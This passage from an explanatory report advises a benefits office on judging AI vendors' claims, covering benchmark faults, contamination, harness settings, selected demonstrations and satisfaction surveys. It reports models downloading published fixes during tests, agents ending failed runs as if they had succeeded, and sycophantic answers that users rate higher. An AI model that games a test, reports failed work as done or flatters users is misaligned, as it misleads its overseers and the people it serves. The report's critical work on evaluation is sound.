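OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these under human supervision, and five engineers independently reviewed each one. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers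 found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The faults fell mainly into four categories, which affect scores in different ways.

| Fault | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The test requires a function name that the task never mentions | Too low, because correct fixes fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The task describes one problem, but the test covers three | Too low, because the model can't know what else to fix |
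| Low-coverage test | The test checks only part of the requested feature | Too high, because incomplete fixes pass |
| Misleading prompt | The task asks for one behaviour and the test expects another | Usually too low, because following the instructions leads to failure |

The reviewers disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1%. This fault should worry buyers most because it lets wrong outputs pass, as METR's maintainers also found. Agent benchmarks outside programming have it too. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of ten popular agent benchmarks, in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of one benchmark's airline booking tasks.

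Some faults in SWE-Bench Pro raise scores and others lower them, so a buyer can't correct a score by adding or subtracting 30 points. Similar faults also occur in benchmarks whose tasks weren't collected automatically from old software projects. Epoch AI reports that the first version of FrontierMath, its own benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers and 40% of those in its top tier.

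Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training material, also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. SWE-bench takes its problems from public software projects, so the human fixes are public too. To look for signs of contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In one case, a model given a snippet of the task description wrote out the entire fix.

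This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but weaker evidence of how much their scores benefited, which OpenAI did not estimate in points. Contamination can also cancel the effect of a faulty test. A model that has seen the human fix may know the function name that an overly strict test requires, and pass where a better programmer would fail. In one problem, the hidden test required a setting that the task didn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

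Newer scores suggest that something of this kind is common. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 without web access on 492 of the 500 problems, and in one set of runs it failed 34. OpenAI considered the 82 problems it had found to be flawed extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. Even if all 34 failures and the eight excluded problems were among those 82, the model passed at least 40 of them. It may have remembered the fixes or inferred the missing details from the surrounding code, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too pessimistic. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and only an ability to infer missing details would help a buyer with new problems.

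Answers can also leak during the test. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network.

### How common the weaknesses are

The two OpenAI audits looked closely at one family of benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed language model benchmarks more broadly. They filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing by keyword, which left 2,189, and a language model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

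About 59% of the benchmark papers either did not define the ability they were testing or used a definition that experts dispute, as with "harmlessness". About 22% gave no definition, and 47.8% of the rest used a disputed one. This matters most when a buyer extrapolates from a benchmark to the office's work, because the buyer can't judge whether the "legal reasoning" tested resembles that work if nobody has said what the term covers.

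Many benchmarks used whatever data was easy to get, which is called convenience sampling. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 12.3% relied on it entirely and another 27.0% relied on it in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam for students without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

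Only 16.0% of the papers included statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Readers can partly make up for this by calculating a rough margin of error from the number of items, but they have no comparable way to correct for a vague definition or a sample chosen for convenience.

These percentages are approximate. For the 46 papers that two experts read, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out tests that AI companies have released without peer review, including some that vendors quote.

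### The harness and the settings

Even if the benchmark is sound and the model has never seen it, the score may be for a different system from the one the buyer will receive. A language model that carries out tasks works inside a harness, or scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools and manages the conversation. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-Bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code.

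Many such comparisons use only one run of each combination of model and harness, but scores can differ by up to 6 points between runs of the same set-up. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in three harnesses and also reran the same combinations. On their larger set of tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in 8 of 12 comparisons between harnesses. Changing the harness altered the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same harness did.

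But the exceptions were large and depended on the model. The OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the others with one model and 14 points above another harness with a different model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives older figures that suggest the harness matters less for stronger models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. Here too, rankings can be steadier than scores. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models kept the same order in each of three harness settings.

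The harnesses in these studies are mostly mature coding products, with many users to report their faults. The benefits office is buying a less proven system, in which a model runs inside the vendor's own software, with the vendor's instructions and its method of looking up regulations. Hardy and colleagues found that benchmark rankings had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the models inside them, depending on the benchmark. If the brochure quotes the model developer's score, nobody has tested the vendor's assistant on that benchmark.

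Hardware can also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same model in the same harness scored 6 points higher on a test of computer tasks when the engineers removed the limits on memory and processing power. Some of its attempts had crashed under the strict limits, and with more resources it could use methods that needed large programs. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

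Companies that host a model for others may also run it differently than its developer does, for example by storing its parameters less precisely to save money, capping the length of replies or introducing bugs. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted versions of six openly available models with reference copies that the testers ran themselves. Twenty-four of the hosted versions were less accurate than the reference copies by a statistically significant margin.

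Safeguards can also make a model's benchmark score differ from the performance the public gets. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On those prompts, a score for Mythos 5 would not have described what the public received.

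All of this can happen without developers being dishonest. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for models from 2023 to 2025 with the results of its independent runs, and most matched closely. A buyer is more likely to see an accurate score for a different configuration than a false score.

### What to ask about a quoted score

The office can put these questions to the vendor before it gives a benchmark score any weight.

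- Which system earned the score? The answer should name the version of the model, the harness, the settings and the number of attempts at each item. If the office will get a cheaper setting or a different harness, it should ask for a score from that configuration.
- How many items were there, and how many times did the evaluators run the test? A two-point lead on 200 items from one run is no reason to prefer a product.
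- When did the items become public, and could the system reach the web during the test? Items that are private, or newer than the model's training data, give better protection against contamination.
- Has anyone outside the benchmark's own team checked the answer key? If so, the office needs to know whether the faults made the test too strict or too lenient.
- How did competing products do on the same test with the same set-up? Without that comparison, the office can't use the score even for a shortlist.
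- Can the vendor supply the individual items and results? A caseworker could then lay twenty items beside twenty recent letters and see whether they ask for the same kind of work. If the benchmark consists of exam questions with all the facts supplied, and half the letters leave out something essential, the office has learned in an afternoon that the score is a poor guide to its error rate.

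## Demonstrations

After seeing a benchmark score, the office is still unsure how the assistant would handle claimants' letters, so the vendor offers a demonstration. Given a letter about part-time earnings, the assistant produces a clear, accurate draft in a few seconds. How much the office can conclude from that draft depends mostly on what the vendor did before the meeting.

### What goes into a demonstration

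A vendor choosing the inputs for a demonstration will naturally pick letters that the assistant handles well, and this alone can make success very likely. Suppose that the assistant gets 2% of routine letters wrong and 30% of complex ones, such as those involving claimants with income from two countries. It would answer three routine letters correctly 94% of the time ($0.98^3$), but three complex ones only 34% of the time ($0.7^3$).

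The audience also doesn't know how many attempts came before the one it sees. Suppose the assistant drafts a correct reply to a certain difficult letter only 30% of the time, and the vendor makes ten attempts in private. The chance of at least one good take is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97.$$

A vendor can show a real, unaltered draft that it selected because it came out right. A live demonstration makes this selection harder but doesn't prevent it, because the vendor can rehearse with fifty letters and bring the five for which the system's drafts were right every time.

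An editor can also cut a long wait from a recording, or a hint that the presenter had to give. In a live session, the vendor's staff can correct drafts before they reach the screen. The system shown may be a prototype, or may run on a more expensive setting than the one in the contract.

Even if none of this happened, one correct draft proves only that the assistant can do the task, which is the weakest of the claims in the first section.

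### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who test AI agents have separate measures for occasional and dependable success. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k.$$

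Pass@k and pass^k are equal for a single attempt but diverge as the number of attempts grows. An assistant that is right 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), but will get all eight right only 43% of the time (pass^8). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that serve customers, who expect the system to work every time. A programmer with good automated tests can let a model try five times and keep the version that passes. A caseworker has no such test, and would take longer to find the correct draft among five than to write the reply.

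Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured the gap between succeeding once and succeeding reliably in office work. They gave 18 models 507 tasks from settings such as retail, car insurance and staff support, and ran each task 20 times. A simulated customer answered the agent's questions. A program then checked whether the agent had made exactly the right changes to the records and, for some tasks, whether its final message met set requirements. The counts below come from four of the models.

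| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | Tasks solved in some attempts | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but Kimi-K3 is less consistent. With up to 20 private attempts per task, a vendor could show Kimi-K3 succeeding on 94% of the tasks, more than any other model in the study. However, it solved only 13% of the tasks every time, which ranks seventh. (The paper gives its pass^20 as 17.6% because the formula gives partial credit for tasks with, say, 19 successes.) A vendor could show GPT-6 Astra succeeding on fewer tasks, but a buyer who saw it succeed at one would have much better reason to expect it to succeed at that task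 again.

Two systems with the same average success rate can differ in pass^k, like the two in the first section that were both right 80% of the time. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of solving each task, it would solve almost none of them 20 times in a row ($0.665^{20} \approx 0.0003$). It solved 241 tasks 20 times in a row because its successes were concentrated on tasks that it nearly always gets right.

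Some of the variation came from the simulated customer, who phrased things differently from run to run. A deployed system also has to handle varied phrasing. The simulated customer was always cooperative and never changed its mind, so the results may overstate how well the agents would do with real customers.

Newer models show the same divergence. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran coding agents five times on each of a set of expert-written programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. A vendor looking for successful runs to show in a demonstration would prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while a user who gets only one attempt might well prefer GPT-6 Astra.

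Demonstrations also tend to take place under good conditions, with a fast network and every connected service working. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made the services that agents rely on fail or respond slowly at random, in up to 60% of calls. Pass@3, which requires at least one of three attempts to succeed, hardly changed, but pass^3, which requires all three to succeed, dropped sharply. A demonstration that showed only the best of three attempts would therefore have hidden most of the effect of the faults. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient of the three models in this experiment, the gap between the two measures grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points.

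### How selection weakens the evidence

An observation supports one hypothesis over another if it is more likely under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Suppose the office wants to know whether the assistant answers 95% of its letters correctly or only 60%. It draws three letters at random from last month's mail, and the assistant answers all three correctly at the first attempt. The probability of this is $0.95^3 \approx 0.857$ if the rate is 95% and $0.6^3 = 0.216$ if it is 60%, so the result is about four times as likely at the higher rate. If the office considered the two rates equally likely before the test, it should now put the chance that the rate is 95% at about 80%.

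Now suppose the vendor tries ten letters in private and presents three that went well. The better system is practically certain to produce at least three successes, and the worse one will do so 98.8% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.01, so the office should be almost as unsure as it was before the meeting. A system that is right only 30% of the time would produce at least three successes in ten attempts 62% of the time, and in twenty attempts 96% of the time.

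The three drafts on the screen could be identical in both cases. Only the procedure differs, and the office can't see it from the drafts, so it has to ask how the vendor chose the letters and how many attempts the vendor made.

Failures are stronger evidence than successes. The 60% system is about five and a half times as likely as the 95% system to fail on at least one of three random letters. A failure on an input the vendor chose and rehearsed is even more worrying, unless something outside the assistant caused it, such as a dropped connection.

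### Edited, assisted and premature demonstrations

In December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model appeared to watch a person's hands and answer spoken questions in real time. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, the model was responding to still frames and typed prompts, some of which contained help that viewers didn't see. A typed prompt told the model that a rubber duck squeaks, but in the video Gemini seems to work out what the duck is made of from the squeak when the person squeezes it. Google also supplied the rules of a guessing game with a map, along with examples of a right and a wrong answer, though Gemini seems to invent the game in the video.

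Google replied that the prompts and outputs were real and that it had made the video to inspire developers. It had said in the video's description that it sped up the responses, and it had explained the method in a blog post the same day. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video "completely real" at a conference (Fortune, 2023). BBB National Programs announced in 2024 that Google had unlisted the video after an inquiry by an American advertising watchdog. Hsiao may be right about the outputs, but an output is evidence of an ability only together with its input, and the video showed inputs that the model had not received.

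Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors that the app completed online purchases by itself, with a success rate of 93% to 97%. In April 2025, American prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged him with fraud. They allege that the automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. According to Nisli's (2026) summary of the SEC's complaint, engineers also processed orders manually behind the scenes during demonstrations for investors. *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports further allegations that Saniger had staff put investors' orders first so that they would go smoothly, and that he restricted access to a dashboard showing how much the app had automated.

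Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and in June 2026 the case was still awaiting trial. After a 2022 news article questioned the company's use of AI, he allegedly said that people helped with only a few functions, such as payment risk and unusual purchases. If the allegations are true, an investor who placed a test order would have received the right goods without learning anything about the software.

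At its 2024 developer conference, Apple showed a more capable version of its Siri assistant, and it advertised the new features when it launched the iPhone 16 that September. It then significantly delayed them. Nover, in *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises*, cites a Bloomberg report that the technology was a "barely working prototype" when the promotion began. In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit by buyers (Fortune, 2026), without admitting wrongdoing (CTV News). A buyer such as the benefits office needs to know whether the vendor will install the system it demonstrated, and when.

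These cases became public because journalists, regulators or customers looked into them, so they don't show how common such practices are. Ordinary selection is probably much more common, since it requires no deception and leaves nothing to discover.

### What a demonstration is good for

A demonstration is a good way to learn how people would work with the assistant. Caseworkers can see where the draft appears, whether it links to the regulation behind each statement and how many clicks a correction takes. They may notice that the assistant opens each letter in a new window, which would be a nuisance at 10,000 letters a month. If the session is live, they can also time the assistant. These observations don't require a random sample, because the screen layout is the same for every letter.

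A demonstration can also refute an absolute claim. If the vendor says that the assistant never cites a repealed regulation, one such citation disproves the claim.

Failures can look like successes, as they did in Advani's study, so viewers of a demonstration must check the result itself. In 67% of the 79,853 failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent changed something in the records, received no explicit error in the software's last response, and closed the conversation normally. After an agent says it has updated a claimant's address, somebody should open the file to confirm it. A caseworker should check a draft's statements against the rules before anyone judges its tone.

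### Making it informative

The benefits office can turn a sales presentation into evidence by taking control of it. The office should bring its own letters, with personal details removed, and keep them from the vendor until the session starts. Ideally, it should pick them at random from recent mail, because staff who choose by hand may bring only their strangest cases, and the result would then show little about how the system handles ordinary ones.

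The assistant should answer the letters live, in the configuration that the office would buy. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) recommended mandatory live demonstrations after finding that vendors of medical note-taking systems could produce their test notes out of sight. A live demonstration can still involve hidden helpers, as the Nate allegations suggest, so the office should also ask for the system's logs. It could also submit several hundred letters at once, which a hidden person would struggle to answer in a few minutes.

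Every attempt has to count, including those the vendor would like to restart. The office should agree beforehand on what qualifies as a technical fault, and record those faults separately. It can then submit a few letters several times, and reword others without changing their meaning. Rabanser and colleagues treat the ability to handle rewording as a separate aspect of reliability. An agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" should also be able to handle "end my plan". Repeats show whether a success was luck, but they don't enlarge the sample, so five correct replies to one letter should not count as five successes.

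A demonstration could test the system on ten randomly chosen letters, with one attempt at each, in an afternoon. A system that is right 95% of the time would be about 100 times more likely to get all ten right than one that is right 60% of the time, so the test could expose a very poor product. But a 98% system would be only about 1.4 times more likely to get all ten right than a 95% one, so the office would need a much larger sample to tell those two apart. Over a month of 10,000 letters, the 98% system would produce 200 wrong drafts and the 95% system 500.

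## User surveys and ratings

Suppose the benefits office tries the assistant for three months and then surveys its caseworkers. Eight in ten are satisfied, most believe it saves them time, and few remember any mistakes. Unlike a demonstration, this trial uses the office's real letters, which the vendor doesn't choose. But a mistake can lower a caseworker's rating only if the caseworker noticed it.

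Surveys usually cover satisfaction, ease of use, time saved and trust. These matter to a buyer, since even an accurate assistant is of little use if nobody wants to use it. However, a caseworker can answer every question without checking any of the assistant's drafts against the benefits rules, and that check is needed to tell whether the drafts are correct.

### From errors to complaints

Let $e$ be the error rate and $d$ the detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that users recognise as wrong. If users report every error they notice, the share of outputs that draw a justified complaint is

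$$c = e \times d.$$

One hypothetical assistant writes fluently but gets 12% of its drafts wrong, and caseworkers notice 20% of those errors. Another writes plainer drafts and gets 6% wrong, and caseworkers notice 60% of those errors, perhaps because it prints the relevant regulation beside each statement.

| | Fluent assistant | Plainer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 12% | 6% |
| Detection rate | 20% | 60% |
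| Drafts that draw a complaint | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong drafts per 10,000 letters | 1,200 | 600 |
| Wrong drafts that nobody notices | 960 | 240 |

The fluent assistant makes errors twice as often, but users are only a third as likely to notice each one, so it draws fewer complaints. An office that chose by number of complaints would pick the fluent assistant and send out four times as many wrong letters. The less accurate system will look better whenever users' lower chance of noticing each error more than offsets the larger number of errors.

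Some complaints are also mistaken, for instance when a claimant objects to a correct refusal. If users complain about a share $f$ of the correct outputs, the total becomes

$$c = e\,d + (1-e)\,f.$$

With $f$ at 2%, users would complain about 4.2% of the fluent assistant's drafts and 5.5% of the plainer one's. Complaint rates would still rank the two assistants in the wrong order, and about 42% of the complaints about the fluent assistant would be about drafts with no errors.

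The office can't calculate the error rate from complaints unless it knows the detection rate, $d$. Justified complaints on 3% of drafts could mean an error rate of 5% with 60% of errors noticed, or an error rate of 30% with 10% noticed. To estimate $d$, the office could add drafts with known mistakes to the caseworkers' queue, count how many they catch, and stop the rest before they go out. The accuracy of the estimate would depend on how closely the planted mistakes resemble the assistant's own.

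Detection also varies with the type of error. Claimants will spot a misspelt name but probably not last year's earnings limit. If a letter fails to mention the duty to report wages, a reader who doesn't already know about the duty can't tell that it's missing. Claimants also have little reason to query a mistake in their favour. As caseworkers come to trust the assistant, they may check it less. If the detection rate fell from 20% to 10%, complaints would halve even if the drafts were no better.

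### How well people notice wrong answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used 150 medical questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients. The language model GPT-3 answered the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". On their combined verdicts, 56% of the answers counted as high accuracy and 44% as low. In one experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions, each with an answer from either a doctor or the AI, without knowing which.

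| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Completeness and satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 |

Participants rejected about 13% of the low-accuracy answers ($d$ in the terms used above) and about 5% of the high-accuracy ones ($f$). Their judgements were somewhat related to accuracy, but a clinic that relied on them would have missed most of the low-accuracy answers. Participants were also about as willing to follow low-accuracy advice as high-accuracy advice (3.85 and 4.00 out of 5).

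The low-accuracy group included answers that most physicians had marked only "maybe", so people may be better at spotting clear errors than this result suggests. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients, and someone who has lived with an illness for years may know more about it. GPT-3 is now very old, and newer models make fewer mistakes, which lowers $e$, but that doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier to notice.

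Readability may explain part of the result, since participants found both groups of AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers, although the texts were similar in length. In another experiment, people trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when the researchers said a doctor had written them. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while a separate group of physicians who didn't know it rated the two about equally.

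### Flattering answers

A benefits office often has to send correct letters that disappoint people. Claimants who learn that they aren't entitled to anything may rate the letter poorly. They would give a higher rating to an assistant that wrongly promised them money, at least until they found out that the payment wasn't coming. Several experiments suggest that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

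*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a sycophantic model, which affirmed what users already believed, with one that did not. One experiment used hypothetical situations and the other used live conversations. In both, participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality on average. They also had more confidence in the sycophantic model's capability and reliability. A developer that uses such ratings to improve a model could therefore make it more flattering.

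People seem to like flattery only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies about conflicts at home and at work, written at five levels from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirming ones, then fell for the two most flattering levels. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested four versions of an assistant on everyday tasks. The ordinary version had the highest average satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), ahead of both flattering versions.

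But the version with an "objective" manner scored only 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust. The odds that it made participants less confident in their opinions were also about five times as high as for the ordinary version. If some of those opinions were wrong, participants may have given the assistant lower ratings for rightly making them less confident. The number of exchanges per discussion was similar for all four versions, so usage statistics wouldn't have shown the difference.

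Low ratings don't prove that users have discounted a system's answers, either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that a warning can change people's opinion of a chatbot without changing how much the chatbot influences them.

### Preference leaderboards

Vendors sometimes quote a rank on a public leaderboard that runs on user votes. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known example, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The usual way to combine such votes is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ such that

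$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not the error rate. Leaderboards often convert the strengths to a scale like chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

The strengths are calculated from votes, so correctness affects them only if it changes how people vote. Suppose voters compare drafts from the fluent and plainer assistants. If they notice an error in only one draft, they choose the other. Otherwise, they choose the fluent draft 60% of the time. With the detection rates in the first table, the fluent assistant would win 60% of the votes and lead by about 70 points, despite making twice as many errors.

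Even if voters noticed every error, the fluent assistant would still win about 55% of the votes, because in 83% of the comparisons the two drafts would be both right or both wrong, and voters would choose on style. A leaderboard can be a fair guide to which system people enjoy using, and votes by specialists on their own questions are better evidence of correctness. But the office can't work out a system's error rate from its high rank, or even tell which of two systems has the lower error rate.

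### Perceived and measured time savings

Workers often judge an assistant by the time it seems to save them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, compared such impressions with recorded times in a trial at METR, the organisation behind the study of code reviews described earlier. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the equivalent of a coin toss decided whether they could use AI tools. The researchers estimated

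$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1,$$

so a negative $S$ means that AI saved time.

The tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

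The developers recorded how long they spent on each task, and their overall impression at the end contradicted those records. If people can misjudge their own working time, which they experience directly, a caseworker's general feeling that the drafts are accurate deserves at least as much caution.

The first trial doesn't show whether today's tools save time. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. METR estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back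 some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Based on its conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably was speeding developers up by early 2026.

Self-reported gains have grown very large, and they depend heavily on the question asked. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the effect of AI tools. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on which of three questions METR used. People may use AI for extra tasks that are quick to do but not worth much, such as making an unneeded interactive chart. METR also examined seven people whose answers implied at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

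Even an accurate measurement of time saved wouldn't measure correctness. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. The gains for individual developers persisted, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code contribution all grew several times faster. The data had no control group, so AI may not have caused all of these changes. *Vibe Coding* also reports that METR's second trial left the estimate for the original developers essentially unchanged. This doesn't match METR's own figures, so the review's other summaries may also be inaccurate.

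### Satisfaction and accuracy in a government pilot

The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is especially useful because it includes users' opinions, working times and independently marked work. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant inside programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. The department gave out 1,000 licences for three months in late 2024 and asked licence holders to keep a diary of their use for a week. Of the 300 respondents whose diaries it analysed, 72% were satisfied with Copilot, fewer than 1% were dissatisfied and 19% left the question blank.

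The department also asked whether people had encountered "any false or misleading information presented as fact". Twenty-two per cent said yes, 43% said no, 11% didn't know and 22% gave no answer. The figure for those who said yes is a share of people, not of outputs, so it isn't an error rate. Someone who noticed one falsehood in seventy requests counts the same as someone who noticed thirty. The 43% who said no includes both people who received no false information and people who received some and believed it.

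To check the diaries, researchers watched 11 staff members do assigned tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst then scored the results from 1 to 5 for accuracy without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 | 21 |
| PowerPoint slide | 1.5 | 5.0 | 11 | 19 |
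| Summary of reports | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13 | 42 |
| Email | 4.3 | 4.0 | 8 | 8 |

Each average comes from only two or three people, so differences in skill could explain much of the pattern, and the department advises caution. Still, Copilot users made much less accurate slides, though they finished nearly eight minutes sooner.

The diaries matched the marking on some tasks, but not on data analysis. Users were satisfied with only 54% of their attempts to make presentations, the lowest figure for any use, and were generally happy with summaries and emails. For data analysis, they were satisfied with at least 74% of the 48 uses they recorded and estimated an average saving of more than half an hour, but in the observed sessions Copilot users were slower and less accurate than their colleagues. This might be because users notice a poor slide more easily than a wrong total.

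The UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, which covered several departments, reported an average satisfaction score of 7.7 out of 10, and 82% of users did not want to go back to working without Copilot. These results are good evidence that staff valued the tool, but they don't show which tasks it got wrong.

### Medical scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then reviews and signs. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* of 52 studies published between 2023 and 2026. Clinicians' satisfaction was consistently high, but few studies formally audited the notes' accuracy, and only four were randomised trials. The audits found substantial error rates, and missing clinical details were a recurring problem.

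Another review, by researchers at the University of Edinburgh, instead found that work on scribes had concentrated on accuracy, paperwork and time saved, according to Medical Economics (2026). Both reviews could be right if studies often discuss accuracy but seldom check notes against what was said in the room. The Edinburgh team was also looking for work on how organisations introduce scribes, and only 13 of its 27 articles were empirical. A report on a third review, *Digital scribe validation remains at an early stage*, is similarly cautious about the evidence.

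In 2025, Lukac and colleagues published a randomised trial of two AI scribes that covered 48,349 visits with a scribe. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *One note in three* that the trial measured doctors' experience and relied on a survey to collect errors, without auditing the notes. Random assignment can show whether a scribe changed the doctors' experience, but a doctor can't report an omission she overlooked. Fox and colleagues ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations, audited the notes, and found at least one verified failure in about a third of them.

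Glauser (2026), in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, interviewed doctors who use scribes. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician, gets home half an hour earlier and can look at his patients instead of his laptop. He reviews every note, and has corrected one that said a patient from Iran was from Iraq and another that said a patient who had two drinks a week did not drink. He considers his scribe highly accurate and has not noticed any errors in how it summarises. He may be right, but both errors he described were statements in the notes that contradicted something he remembered. A missing symptom would have been harder to spot.

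Glauser's interviewees objected when Ontario's auditor general reported errors in all 20 scribes that the province had approved, partly because doctors are supposed to review every note. This is a reasonable objection, since patients are affected by the note that the doctor signs. If doctors correct every error they notice, the error rate after review is

$$e(1-d).$$

The defence therefore depends on the detection rate, which satisfaction surveys don't measure. In the earlier example, review would reduce the fluent assistant's error rate from 12% to 9.6% and the plainer assistant's from 6% to 2.4%.

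The benefits to doctors are still real. Glauser cites a study of 263 American physicians in which the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. A hospital might reasonably buy a scribe for that reason, provided it gets evidence about whether the notes are correct from another source.

### Who answers the survey

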